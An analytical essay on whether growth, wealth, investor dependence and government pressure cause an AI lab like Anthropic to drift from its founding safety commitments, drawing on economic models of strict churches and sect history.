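A made-up example shows how quickly growth can change a company's average member. Suppose we could measure each employee's commitment to the founding purpose from 0 to 1. Let there be 200 early staff at 0.9 and 4,800 later hires at 0.6. The average is

(200 × 0.9 + 4,800 × 0.6) / 5,000 = 0.612

The average in this example falls by almost a third even though nobody has changed their mind. Early staff make up only 4 percent of the company, so the average depends almost entirely on the new hires.

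Selective hiring can prevent most of this fall, and the formula for regression to the mean shows how. Suppose applicants average 0.5, and the company hires only those who seem in interviews to be at 0.9. Interviews are imperfect, so the people it hires will on average be less committed than they seemed. If interview scores and true commitment have the same mean and spread, the average hire will be at

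0.5 + correlation × (0.9 − 0.5)

where the correlation now measures how well interviews reveal commitment. At 0.25, new hires average 0.6, as in the first example. At 0.75 they average 0.8, and the company as a whole averages 0.804.

Rapid growth makes it harder to select for commitment. A company that needs thousands of people may have to accept applicants who seem less committed, or recruit where commitment is rarer. Interviews may also become less informative as the jobs grow more valuable, because applicants have more reason to say what the interviewer wants to hear.

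Anthropic still recruits people with a long record of concern about AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was joining the company to help design the character of Claude, its AI model. He had worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, since 2019, researching how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. A record that long is much harder to fake than an answer in an interview, though one hire doesn't show what the average recruit is like.

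The average may also be the wrong measure. If one in ten of the 4,800 later hires were as committed as the early staff, the company would have gained 480 such people, more than twice the number it started with, even as their share of the workforce fell. Influence is unequal too. If the 200 early staff had half the say in company decisions, an average weighted by influence would be 0.75 instead of 0.612. Dilution should therefore change everyday conversation among staff sooner than it changes company policy, at least while the founders are in charge.

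### Wealth, and pledges to give it away

Unlike many founders of sects, Anthropic's founders were never poor. Several had been senior staff at OpenAI, in one of the best-paid industries in the world. Regression to the mean therefore can't explain their rising wealth, which came from owning part of a company whose value grew enormously. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down*, reports that the stock market listing in November 2026 created hundreds of millionaires. The company's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day of trading and has since slipped towards $1 trillion, according to Nolan.

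This wealth could affect beliefs more directly than a Methodist's did. A prosperous Methodist owned a farm or a shop, and would have kept it if the church had stayed strict. Anthropic employees may hold most of their wealth in Anthropic shares, and could lose money if a safety commitment delayed a product or led the company to turn away a customer. This gives them a financial reason to doubt that the commitment is necessary, though the doubt could still be correct, and employees may resist the incentive.

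Rising wealth could also slow the drift in two ways. First, Anthropic says it wants to show that a company can build AI carefully and also succeed commercially. If its reputation for safety attracts customers, keeping its commitments could raise the value of its shares. Second, people who no longer need a salary can resign in protest more easily, so a richer staff might be more outspoken. No evidence yet shows whether wealth speeds or slows drift overall.

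Amodei seems to be aware of the problem. Fore reports that he wants new hires to care about more than money, and asks them to tell the rival companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. This might help with recruiting and with the company's hope of influencing its rivals, since a competitor that keeps hearing the same reason may act on it.

The founders have also promised to give away most of their wealth. Vendrov remembers a recruiter asking him in 2022 or 2023 whether he wanted to pledge two-thirds of his shares to charity, and saying that all the co-founders had done so. Nobody could know then what the shares would be worth.

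A pledge like this weakens the ordinary motive for wanting to be rich but does not remove it. A founder with $3 billion who gave away two-thirds would still have $1 billion. A founder who plans to donate the money may also want the shares to rise as much as anyone else does, because a higher price means more money for good causes. The pledge is good evidence that the founders did not start the company just to enrich themselves, but weaker evidence that the company's success does not affect their judgment.

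### How far the staff still differ from the public

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey to compare what Anthropic's staff and American adults expect from AI. The comparison partly measures how much the company still differs from its environment.

| Question | Staff | US public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
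| AI will be able to do at least 80 percent of my current work by 2030 | over half | 5% (workers) |
| AI cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less | 59% | 26% (those who use AI at work) |

These large differences are quite specific, because the two groups mostly agreed about what AI can do now. They also reasoned alike about its effects, since in both groups people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment.

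The two samples differ in ways that could affect the comparison. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary by 박정환 (2026), gives the details. The 1,334 employees answered an internal poll in August 2026, and the researchers did not weight their answers to match the whole workforce. The 10,980 members of the public came from an opt-in online panel and were weighted to resemble the adult population. The public could answer "don't know", and the researchers excluded those answers, while staff could only skip a question. These differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of 52 percentage points.

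The gap is harder to interpret. The questions in the table are about what AI will be able to do, and a person can expect dramatic progress without worrying about it. Employees of OpenAI might well give similar answers, in which case the survey measures how the AI industry's expectations differ from everyone else's. The surveyed staff also use the technology constantly, so their expectations may come more from experience at work than from the beliefs on which the company was founded.

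The gap could also close if the public moved toward the staff's view. When the pollsters asked 7,613 Americans the same questions in September, 44 percent expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, up from 39 percent.

We would learn more from questions about safety. *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025. Asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 44 percent put prioritising safety over growth among their top three choices, and 27 percent chose slowing development for safety. On these questions, a highly committed staff might be closer to the public than an uncommitted one, so a strong founding creed would not always distance a lab from society. Anthropic's employees use AI at least as heavily as the respondents who used it every day both at work and at home, and the survey found that those respondents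 were markedly less inclined than others to want it slowed or stopped.

A reasonable test of dilution would be to ask staff the same questions and compare their answers by the year they joined. This would miss early employees who had resigned. If the most worried had left, the remaining early staff would look too much like the newcomers, and the survey would understate the effect of growth.

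## Strict demands, free riders and the pull of a larger market

In *Why Strict Churches Are Strong* (1994), the economist Laurence Iannaccone argued that a group can deter half-hearted members by making membership harder, and that this is why burdensome rules so often go with devoted congregations. This gives a sect a practical reason to stay strict. Later economists have adapted his model to explain why most groups ask less of their members.

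Iannaccone defined strictness as the degree to which a group makes activities outside it more burdensome for its members. The rules can be about almost anything. Ferguson (2014) points out in *The Optimal Level of Strictness and Congregational Growth* that Orthodox Jews wear side curls and Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions.

### How a useless rule can pay for itself

Members of a church produce much of what they enjoy there. The singing is better when everyone sings, and donations pay for a building that all of them use. This tempts people to free ride, which means enjoying what a group produces while contributing little to it. *Religious Clubs* (Carvalho, 2018) gives a secular example. In the summer of 1967, students in San Francisco offered free food, clothing and medical care. The next year, people with no attachment to the students' movement came for these benefits, and the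 movement collapsed.

Suppose a church has ten members. Five are committed and give ten hours a week each, at a cost of 3, which is what the time would have been worth to them elsewhere. Five are casual and give two hours, at a cost of 2. Everyone enjoys the average contribution:

(5 × 10 + 5 × 2) / 10 = 6

A committed member's net gain is 6 − 3 = 3, and a casual member's is 6 − 2 = 4.

Now suppose the church requires everyone to wear odd clothes. This reduces what a committed member gains by 2 and what a casual member gains by 9, because casual members spend more of their lives among outsiders. A casual member who stayed would end up with 6 − 2 − 9 = −5, so the casual members leave. The average contribution then rises to 10, and each committed member gains 10 − 3 − 2 = 5. The committed members are better off than before, even though the clothes do nothing except drive people away.

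The rule works only if its burden is less than 4 for committed members and more than about 6.7 for casual ones. At a burden of 4, the committed members' gain would be back at 3, and beyond that they would do better to put up with the free riders. The burden on casual members must be high enough to keep out all five, because the church becomes more attractive as they leave. At 5.5, only three would leave. The average would then be about 7.7, and the other two would gain slightly by staying.

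This effect is called screening. Carvalho distinguishes it from substitution, in which a group's rules make outside activities less rewarding, so members put more time into the group. The example shows why a church might need both. If one of the five remaining members stopped contributing, the average would fall from 10 to 8, but that member would save 3 and finish with 8 − 2 = 6, more than the 5 they would get by contributing. If the rules also forbade most of what people do for fun, so that ten spare hours were worth only 1, the idle member would save 1 instead of 3 and finish with 4, so contributing would be better.

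### What members of strict churches give

In an experiment that Carvalho describes, Aimone and colleagues had people play a game in which they could keep money or put it into a common pool. Players could choose to join groups that taxed whatever they kept, and did. The tax left members of these groups better off, mainly because it screened out free riders.

Survey data point the same way, but less clearly. McBride (2014), in *Why Churches Need Free-riders*, compares what Americans gave to their churches in the late 1980s. Members of six strict denominations gave 3.4 percent of their income on average, and members of six others gave 2.2 percent. Without the Latter-day Saints, who gave 6.2 percent, the strict average would be about 2.9 percent. Episcopalians, who are not considered strict, gave 3.5 percent, while Jehovah's Witnesses gave 2.0 percent. Donations are an incomplete measure of what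 members contribute, however, since Witnesses also spend a lot of time preaching door to door.

Strict churches still have plenty of free riders. McBride notes that nearly eight million Jehovah's Witnesses preach each month, and that a similar number of people attend meetings without actively contributing. Latter-day Saint bishops direct home visits and other help to members they know give little. The simple model can't explain this generosity. McBride argues that people become willing to contribute by taking part, so a church has to support newcomers for a while as an investment. On this view, strict rules screen out the people who would have remained free riders. The Amish and Hasidic Jews support only their own children in this way, which avoids the risk of investing in outsiders who never contribute.

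### Why most groups ask for less

If costly demands make a group better, we would expect most groups to demand more than they do. Makowsky (2010) points out in *A Theory of Liberal Churches* that in Iannaccone's original model, members always do best in a group that demands either everything or nothing. Yet Americans in a 2005 survey gave their congregations time and money worth an average of 3.6 percent of what they could have earned by working all their available hours.

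Makowsky thought the trouble came from assuming that everyone had the same income. He simulated 1,089 people with unequal wages, who repeatedly chose among their neighbours' groups. Moderate groups now survived, and in some runs dominated. People on low wages gave more of their time, while people on high wages had more money but would not join a group that took away much of their earning power. Moderate demands kept out the worst free riders without driving away everyone who was well off. The well-off members did some free riding, which was part of why they stayed.

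Chen, McBride and Short, in *Dynamics of Religious Group Growth and Survival*, give a formula for how much strictness a person wants. Let λ be the share of members' time that a group requires, and let r be the value of a person's time outside the group, on a scale set by what the group produces. If everyone in the group has the same r and gives what it asks, each member's benefit is

√λ + r(1 − λ)

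The first term is what members produce together, and it grows more slowly as they give more. The second is what they get from the rest of their time. The benefit is greatest when

λ = 1 / (4r²)

Someone whose outside time is worth 0.5 wants a group that takes all their time. At 1 the ideal is a quarter of their time, and at 2 it is a sixteenth. Doubling the value of people's outside opportunities therefore cuts the strictness they want by three-quarters. In this model, prosperous members want a laxer church even if their faith is as strong as ever, because the time a strict church takes is worth more to them elsewhere. Niebuhr, by contrast, thought prosperity made believers more comfortable with the world.

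Leaders have their own reason to relax their demands. Carvalho and Mark Koyama argue that a group wants its members' time when wages are low, but does better when wages are high to let them mix with outsiders, earn well and donate. They use this to explain how Jewish communities responded when emancipation gave them access to the wider economy in the nineteenth century. A liberal Reform movement arose in Germany, while an ultra-Orthodox movement in Eastern Europe became stricter than the tradition it was defending. Carvalho and Sacks (2021) add that when every member benefits from a larger membership, a leader must choose between a large, inclusive group and a small, strict one.

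### What keeps the strict end occupied

A niche is the part of a market made up of people who want a similar level of strictness. The sociologists Rodney Stark and Roger Finke suppose that preferences follow a bell curve, so the largest niches are in the middle, where people want some strictness but not too much. A group that wants to be large will then be drawn towards the middle, which raises the question of why any group stays at the strict end.

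Economists approach this with a model that Harold Hotelling devised in 1929 for competing businesses. The model represents strictness as a line from 0 to 1. Each group picks a point on the line, and each person joins the group nearest their own preference, or no group if 0 is nearer. McBride (2005), in *Why Hasn't Economic Growth Killed Religion?*, considers a case where preferences are spread evenly along the line and a group needs a sixth of the population to be worth running. Three groups can settle at 1/6, 3/6 and 5/6. The strictest and the middle group each get a third of the population, the laxest gets a quarter, and the remaining twelfth join nothing.

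The threat of a new competitor keeps the strictest group at 5/6. If it moved to 4/6, it would at first gain members. It would keep everyone at the strict end, who have nowhere else to go, and take some of the middle group's members, for a total of five-twelfths of the population. But a third of the population would then want more strictness than any group offered. A new group could set up just to the strict side of the old one and take nearly all of them, about twice as many as it needs, leaving the old group with a twelfth. If the old group stays at 5/6, a stricter newcomer would get slightly less than a sixth, which is too few to make entering worthwhile.

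So the threat of a stricter rival keeps the strictest group where it is, and that threat depends on how cheaply a rival can start. If m is the smallest share of the population that a group can live on, the strictest group settles at

1 − m

If preferences for strictness are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the share of the population a new group needs (m) rises from a sixth to a third, the strictest group can relax from 5/6 to 2/3 without leaving room for a stricter rival. If preferences follow a bell curve instead, the strictest group settles where the share of people who want something stricter equals m. If the whole population comes to prefer less strictness, the strictest group relaxes too.

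Competition can make a group stricter as well as laxer. McBride (2019), in *Spatial Models of Religious Market Competition*, reviews a model by Pedro Barros and Nuno Garoupa of a single church whose members become free to leave religion altogether. If belonging is valuable in itself, the church relaxes its demands to keep them. If it isn't, the church gives up on its lukewarm members and becomes stricter. McBride also points out that strictness is usually the only thing people care about in such models, and that the models leave out the internal pressures that make a group change, such as its founders' children growing up.

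### Ferguson's test of the right amount of strictness

Iannaccone accepted that a group can be too strict and called the best degree of strictness its optimal level. Ferguson tested whether a rule helps a congregation grow only when the people it might recruit already want such a rule. He first used a 2005 survey of 1,721 Americans to compare Protestant traditions' views on drinking and premarital sex. Liberal, moderate and conservative Protestants all disapproved of premarital sex more than people with no religion did. Moderate and conservative Protestants also disapproved more of alcohol, but liberal Protestants did not differ significantly from the unreligious on it.

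He then turned to a congregational survey from 2000, which included more than 9,000 congregations in these traditions. He tested whether those that heavily emphasized abstaining were more likely to have grown by at least 5 percent since 1995, after adjusting for factors such as size, age and local population growth. The table gives the odds of growth for congregations with this emphasis relative to others in the same tradition. An odds ratio of 1.73 means that a congregation with an otherwise even chance of growing has about a 63 percent chance.

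| Tradition | Emphasis on avoiding alcohol | Emphasis on avoiding premarital sex |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 1.73 | 1.54 |
| Moderate | 1.55 | 1.34 |
| Liberal | 1.36 (not significant) | 1.55 |

Only one result was not significant, and Ferguson had predicted this because liberal Protestants had shown no wish for a rule about alcohol. He concludes that strictness helps only when it matches the niche.

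The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Only 69 liberal congregations put heavy emphasis on avoiding alcohol, and a rough calculation from that number suggests the true figure could be between about 0.8 and 2.2. The estimate of 1.36 is slightly higher than the 1.34 for moderate churches and sex, but the latter was statistically significant because more than 1,300 moderate churches stressed the subject. The results fit Ferguson's idea, but they fit the simpler idea that strict congregations of every kind tend to grow almost as well. The survey also recorded what churches preached, which may differ from what they required.

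### Are strict churches strong, or just fertile?

The sociologist Gerald Marwell answered Iannaccone in 1996 with a comment titled *We Still Don't Know If Strict Churches Are Strong, Much Less Why*. Whether they are strong depends partly on what "strong" means. Strict churches collect a larger share of each member's income, but a church with richer members can collect as much while asking for a smaller share. In McBride's figures, Presbyterians gave $722 a year and the stricter Southern Baptists $734. Surveys also can't easily show whether strict rules strengthen a church by keeping out free riders or devoted people simply like rules. The common-pool experiment is better evidence on that point, though a game played for small sums is very different from belonging to a church.

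Michael Hout, Andrew Greeley and Melissa Wilde raised a more damaging objection in 2001. They asked why a growing share of American Protestants belonged to conservative denominations. For people born between 1903 and 1973, they found that 76 percent of the shift came from conservative women having more children and having them earlier. Conversions from mainline to conservative churches had not increased.

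Ferguson cites a reply by Jeremy Thomas and Daniel Olson (2010), who found that strictness still helped congregations grow after they accounted for fertility. Iannaccone's defenders can also say that he was explaining devotion and that growth was only a by-product. Both replies seem fair, but neither shows that strict churches were winning over large numbers of their rivals' members. Chen and colleagues' model suggests that they could hardly have done so. Very strict groups in the model die out unless they have high birth rates and keep most of their children, while moderate groups survive because they suit the many people with moderate opportunities elsewhere.

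Unlike a sect that can raise its members' children in the faith, an AI lab must recruit every member from outside. In Chen and colleagues' model, extreme strictness fails under that condition.

*The Debate*, an essay critical of Iannaccone, objects that he has a theory of group membership rather than of religion, since it applies equally well to fraternities and chess clubs. That is a fair criticism of a theory of religion, but the same breadth makes the theory easier to apply to AI labs. Iannaccone himself extended it to communes, political parties and work groups. The essay also objects that he ignores doctrine, which is more of a problem here because strict demands can select committed people without ensuring that they are committed to what the founders cared about.

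### Which demands would screen a lab's staff

An employer can limit free riding by checking people's work and by promoting or dismissing them. Carvalho notes that churches find this hard because they can't observe sincerity and paying people to be devout is taboo. A lab is an employer, so it doesn't need strict demands such as unusual dress to get its engineers to write code.

The model fits better where managers can't easily see who is making an effort, and care over safety is often hard to see. A researcher who spends an extra week on a worrying test result bears the burden personally, while the whole company shares the benefit. A colleague who ignores a similar result may never be found out. A lab might therefore gain from demands that deter people who would ignore such results. These demands must be harder on those people than on the committed, and many of the burdens of working at a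 lab aren't.

| Burden on staff | Who minds it most | Likely effect on average concern for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Long hours | People with other calls on their time | Little or none |
| Lower pay than rivals offer | People who came for the money | Raises it |
| Giving away shares | People who meant to keep the proceeds | Raises it |
| Delaying a product over a safety worry | People who doubt the danger | Raises it |
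| Disapproval from the AI safety movement | People who belong to that movement | Lowers it |

The model predicts these effects, but nobody has measured them. Long hours are common across the industry and probably select for ambition as much as for anything else. Lower pay may have screened Anthropic's first recruits, who were joining a new company with uncertain prospects, but it can't screen much now that the company's shares have made hundreds of its employees rich. The pledge to give away shares would probably be a good screen if the job required it, but the early employee who described it recalled a recruiter asking whether he wanted to make it, so it was optional.

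A strict church's demands drive away free riders, but disapproval from the safety movement can drive away the people most committed to safety. When Anthropic was new, joining it could bring a person closer to friends who worried about AI. Now some of the company's harshest critics belong to the safety movement. A recruit with no ties to the movement loses nothing by this, while a deeply worried one may lose friends. In the church example, a penalty of 4 on the committed members alone would cut their gain from 3 to −1, so they would leave, and the average contribution would drop from 6 to 2. Whether or not the critics are right about the company, their pressure could leave it with fewer people who share their worries.

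### Does a reputation for safety attract staff?

Ferguson's idea suggests that strict safety practices should attract people who already want a careful employer but have little appeal to anyone else. That group was probably large enough to staff a company of a few hundred. It is less likely to supply the thousands who now work at Anthropic, so we would expect the company to keep the safety practices that ordinary engineers also like and to come under pressure to relax the rest.

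Anthropic appears to have been good at attracting and keeping people. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire reported that 80 percent of Anthropic's staff stayed for at least two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. Engineers were also eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. These figures are from before most of the current staff arrived.

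It is harder to credit safety for this record. DeepMind kept its staff almost as well, even though it belongs to Google, the company that OpenAI's founders set out to oppose. Anthropic's shares were also rising quickly, which gave employees a financial reason to stay. Individual stories do suggest that reputation mattered to some recruits. Dario Amodei has asked new hires to explain their decision to the rivals they turned down. This implies that he expects the answers to be flattering, but we don't know what the answers are.

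Better evidence would come from people who had offers from Anthropic and another lab at similar pay. If those with a record of concern about AI chose Anthropic much more often than others did, its reputation would partly explain their choice. The labs have not published such figures. There is also no public evidence on whether staff who leave Anthropic are more or less worried about safety than those who stay, which matters more for drift than how many leave.

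### Customers don't have to believe

A half-hearted worshipper makes the service worse for everyone else. A customer who uses Claude to tidy a spreadsheet and has never thought about the dangers of AI does no such harm to other customers, and pays the same price as a believer. Customers may help to improve a product by reporting faults, but they can do that whatever their convictions. A lab therefore has a reason to select its staff for commitment but, on Iannaccone's reasoning, almost none to select its customers that way. It may still turn some customers away because they are dangerous.

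A strict church that relaxes its demands to attract more people risks spoiling what its existing members enjoy, which gives it a reason to stay strict even if it wants to grow. A lab has much less of a reason, because when it relaxes a rule to win customers, the loss falls only on the staff who cared about the rule.

Customers may want some strictness for their own reasons. A hospital might prefer a model that admits uncertainty and refuses risky requests, while a novelist might find the refusals maddening. If enough customers are like the hospital, caution helps a lab sell its model, and the lab can be both careful and large. But these customers are buying a product that is safe for them to use. Someone who wants reliable answers about drug doses has no particular reason to want the lab to stop training a more powerful model, even if its founders would once have thought that necessary.

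The threat of a stricter rival is also weaker for labs than for churches. Anthropic's founding looks like the move McBride's model predicts, in which a new group forms on the strict side of one that has shifted towards the middle. But a breakaway lab needs investors to pay for its computing power, and few are likely to do so just because a small number of people want a stricter lab.

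## Dependence on investors, customers and governments

A lab that needs outside money to start will usually need more to keep going, and whoever supplies it can ask for something in return. In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the management scholars Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued that an outsider's power over an organisation depends on how much the organisation needs what the outsider supplies, how freely the outsider can withhold it, and how easily the organisation could get it elsewhere. This dependence can cause drift even when leaders still believe everything the founders believed, because they may accept an outsider's terms if they think losing the money or the licence would harm the mission more than conceding the disputed point.

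Dependence can also build on itself. If a group makes a concession to get permission to open a college, it then has a college to protect, so the next official who threatens the college has more leverage than the last official had.

### Two sects and the state

Ronald Lawson's *Sect-State Relations* (1995) compares Seventh-day Adventists and Jehovah's Witnesses, who both drew their ideas from the followers of William Miller, a Baptist preacher who expected Christ to return in 1844. At first, both groups thought the world was about to end, kept out of politics, expected governments to persecute them and refused to bear arms. A century later, Adventist leaders were courting presidents, while Witnesses in many countries were still at odds with the state.

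Between 1870 and 1901 the Adventists built 16 colleges and high schools, a medical school and 75 hospitals and sanitariums. Such institutions need permits, and many later sought accreditation and public money. Governments could jail Witnesses but had little to offer them, because the Witnesses had no colleges or professional clergy. Lawson's *Broadening the Boundaries of Church-Sect Theory* (1998) reports that in Africa the Witnesses refused to build schools even when local people asked for them.

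| Period | Adventists | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| First World War | In the US, redefined their refusal to fight as unarmed service in the army. In Germany, agreed to bear arms, even on Saturdays | Refused to serve. In 1918, with their leaders in prison, joined a day of prayer for victory and allowed members to buy war bonds, then repudiated the compromise |
| 1930s | In Germany, praised Hitler's government, and most conscripts bore arms. In the US, began training medics under army officers | In 1933, issued a declaration courting the Nazis, then returned to defiance |
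| 1950s and 1960s | Supplied paid military chaplains and volunteers for biological warfare research; began accepting government aid for schools and hospitals | Refused both military service and its civilian alternative. In 1962, returned to teaching that members should obey laws that don't conflict with God's |
| 1970s | In 1972, left military service to each member's conscience | Kept the ban on alternative service, although many members doubted its basis in scripture |

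In some countries Adventists and governments traded favours. An Adventist college in Chile lacked accreditation, so it invited General Pinochet to visit while the country's Catholic cardinal was attacking him over human rights. The college president thanked God in front of television cameras for sending Pinochet to save the nation, and the college then got its accreditation.

The clearest case of a threat comes from South Korea. In the 1950s and 1960s, about 100 Adventists there went to prison for refusing to bear arms, in line with the church's official position. In 1973 the government ordered colleges to train their students with weapons, and the Adventist college faced closure if it refused. The church's world headquarters advised that the matter was not worth serious trouble with the government, and the college complied.

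The dates don't all fit this explanation. German Adventists agreed to bear arms in 1914, and American Adventists became army medics a few years later, but the American church did not start accepting public money for its institutions until the 1950s. Patriotism and fear of punishment better explain the early concessions. Lawson attributes the difference between the two groups to seven factors, and dependence on the state is not one of them. In his account, the schools matter mainly because they made Adventists prosperous. A survey found two-thirds of American Adventist men in professional, managerial or white-collar jobs, whereas fewer than 5 percent of Witnesses had finished college. The schools may therefore have softened the church through their graduates as much as through their need for accreditation.

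The Witnesses' leaders were also sometimes willing to bargain. In 1933 their president, Joseph Rutherford, went to Berlin and prepared a declaration that criticised Jews, Britain and the United States and claimed that Witnesses and Nazis shared goals. Members distributed 2.1 million copies. Two days after the congress that launched it, the Nazis stepped up the persecution, and Rutherford went back to defying them. The compromise of 1918 had failed in the same way, so a group may stay strict partly because nobody will accept its concessions.

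The Witnesses softened after the American state had made concessions to them. Between 1938 and 1953 they took 45 cases to the Supreme Court and won 36. They then dropped Rutherford's teaching that governments were demonic, though they still stayed out of politics and the army.

### OpenAI and the price of computing power

As a nonprofit, OpenAI received a little over $130 million in donations, and by 2019 its leaders had concluded that they would need billions, mostly for computing power and staff. They set up a company under the nonprofit's control that could take investment but capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

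In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. By 2023 it had committed about $13 billion. Microsoft had no seat on the board that dismissed Sam Altman that November, but it offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. The directors had the legal right to choose a chief executive, but they reinstated Altman once nearly all the staff could move to Microsoft, which had computing power available for them.

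Later investors put their terms in writing. Those who supplied $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not become a more conventional company within two years. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group that led a $40 billion round in 2025, could cut its contribution if OpenAI had not done so by the end of that year.

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that the nonprofit would give up control of the business. It reversed that part of the plan in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose consent it needed in practice. The restructuring in October removed the caps on returns and gave investors ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the company's board and received about 26 percent of the shares, while Microsoft held about 27 percent. The attorneys general also secured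 a rule that directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions.

Critics objected that the nonprofit had given up its claim to all profits above the caps, which could have been worth far more than its new shares if OpenAI ever built artificial general intelligence. Altman answered that the caps had made sense when one AI developer seemed likely to dominate, but not with many strong competitors. OpenAI also pointed out that the nonprofit's shares made it one of the richest charities in the world.

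OpenAI's history fits Pfeffer and Salancik's argument closely. The company needed computing power, few firms could pay for enough of it, and those firms were free to refuse. Dependence pulls an organisation towards what its suppliers want, and sometimes they want it to stay as it was. The attorneys general also had something OpenAI needed, and they used this to preserve part of the founding arrangement.

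### Anthropic's backers

Anthropic spread its dependence more widely. Amazon had invested $8 billion by the end of 2024, and Google had also invested. Both rent computing power to Anthropic. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* notes that Anthropic sells its models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and counts the full amount customers pay as revenue, including the cloud companies' share. Because Anthropic can buy from three large cloud companies, it is in a better position than OpenAI was in 2019, when it had only Microsoft. But there are few cloud companies of that size, and Google also competes with Anthropic for customers.

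The clearest change in where Anthropic would seek money concerns the Gulf states. In 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its Anthropic shares, Anthropic reportedly ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer, although an Abu Dhabi state fund bought a large block. In a staff memo leaked in July 2025, Dario Amodei said Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators and said he was not thrilled about it. But he wrote that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without that money. That September, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund took part in a $13 billion funding round for Anthropic.

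Critics called this hypocritical, since Amodei had often warned against letting authoritarian governments gain power through AI. He answered that the danger lay in giving them computing power or control, and that a purely financial stake gave them neither. He also conceded that the hope of further investment could give such investors some soft power. He wrote that Anthropic should see how much it could raise without conditions, and hold firm if investors tried to set them. No public evidence shows that Gulf investors have since asked for a change in how Anthropic builds or sells its models. But the company gave up its reluctance about who should profit from its success because it needed capital, as its dependence on investors would predict.

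### $895 billion in promises

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion from the public and another $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). It needed so much because of spending commitments it had already disclosed. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports $895.4 billion in commitments for computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within twelve months. That total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

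Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, 47 percent more than in the second, but the company returned to an operating loss, according to Euronews' *Anthropic swings to loss as massive compute bill looms over IPO* (2026). Its net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion. The net loss for the first nine months of the year was $104 billion, but $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment related to financing agreements, so the total is a poor measure of whether the business covers its costs.

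The commitments matter more for drift than the losses because they make Anthropic depend on its own growth. A rough calculation compares the revenue the company would take in over the following year at different growth rates with the $70 billion that falls due.

| Growth each quarter | Revenue over the next four quarters |
|---|---|
| None | $68 billion |
| 10 percent | $87 billion |
| 47 percent | $195 billion |

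With no growth, the payments due would alone exceed Anthropic's revenue. If growth continued at 47 percent, they would take little more than a third of it. The $107 billion from the listing would cover about a year and a half of payments at that level. But the remaining $825 billion falls due later, and Anthropic can meet it only by growing much larger or raising more money.

Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power make it more expensive to hold a model back for further tests. A company that pays for computing month by month can spend less during the delay, but one that has committed in advance loses sales and still owes the bill. Anthropic could also use the computing power for safety research, so the commitments don't determine how the company uses it. They do mean that a long delay would hurt the company more in 2027 than in 2022, even if everyone there worried about safety as much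 as before.

New shareholders have very little voting power, but they can also put pressure on Anthropic by selling their shares. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that safety decisions that were bad for profits would affect the share price, which would give investors reason to press the company. A fall in the price would also reduce the wealth of Anthropic's 5,300 employees, who together hold an estimated $232 billion in equity. Amodei rejected the worry on the day of the listing. He promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and said the money only strengthened its resolve.

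### The Pentagon's demands

Besides refusing to buy, governments can prohibit, punish, and tell others not to buy. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested how the company would respond when a government did several of these things at once.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, then wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, dated 26 February 2026, Amodei refused to allow two uses.

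He objected to mass surveillance of Americans on principle. He pointed out that officials can already buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could combine these into a picture of anyone's life, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent it. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved, on more practical grounds. He thought they might one day be critical to national defence, but that today's AI was too unreliable to run them. Anthropic had offered to help make it more reliable, but the Department had not accepted.

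Amodei wrote that Anthropic's contracts with the Department had never included either use. The appeals court's opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), likewise describes Anthropic as refusing to relax prohibitions in a contract. The company was therefore defending existing limits rather than imposing new ones on a customer that already relied on its product.

Anthropic also knew the likely consequences of keeping its limits. Amodei's statement lists the Department's threats to drop Anthropic, to designate it a "supply chain risk", and to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make it remove the limits. According to Scientific American, a senior official had already told the news site Axios that the government would make Anthropic "pay a price".

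The next day President Trump announced that the government would remove Anthropic from all federal systems, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced the designation. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the same day. It accepted the standard of lawful use, but said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons.

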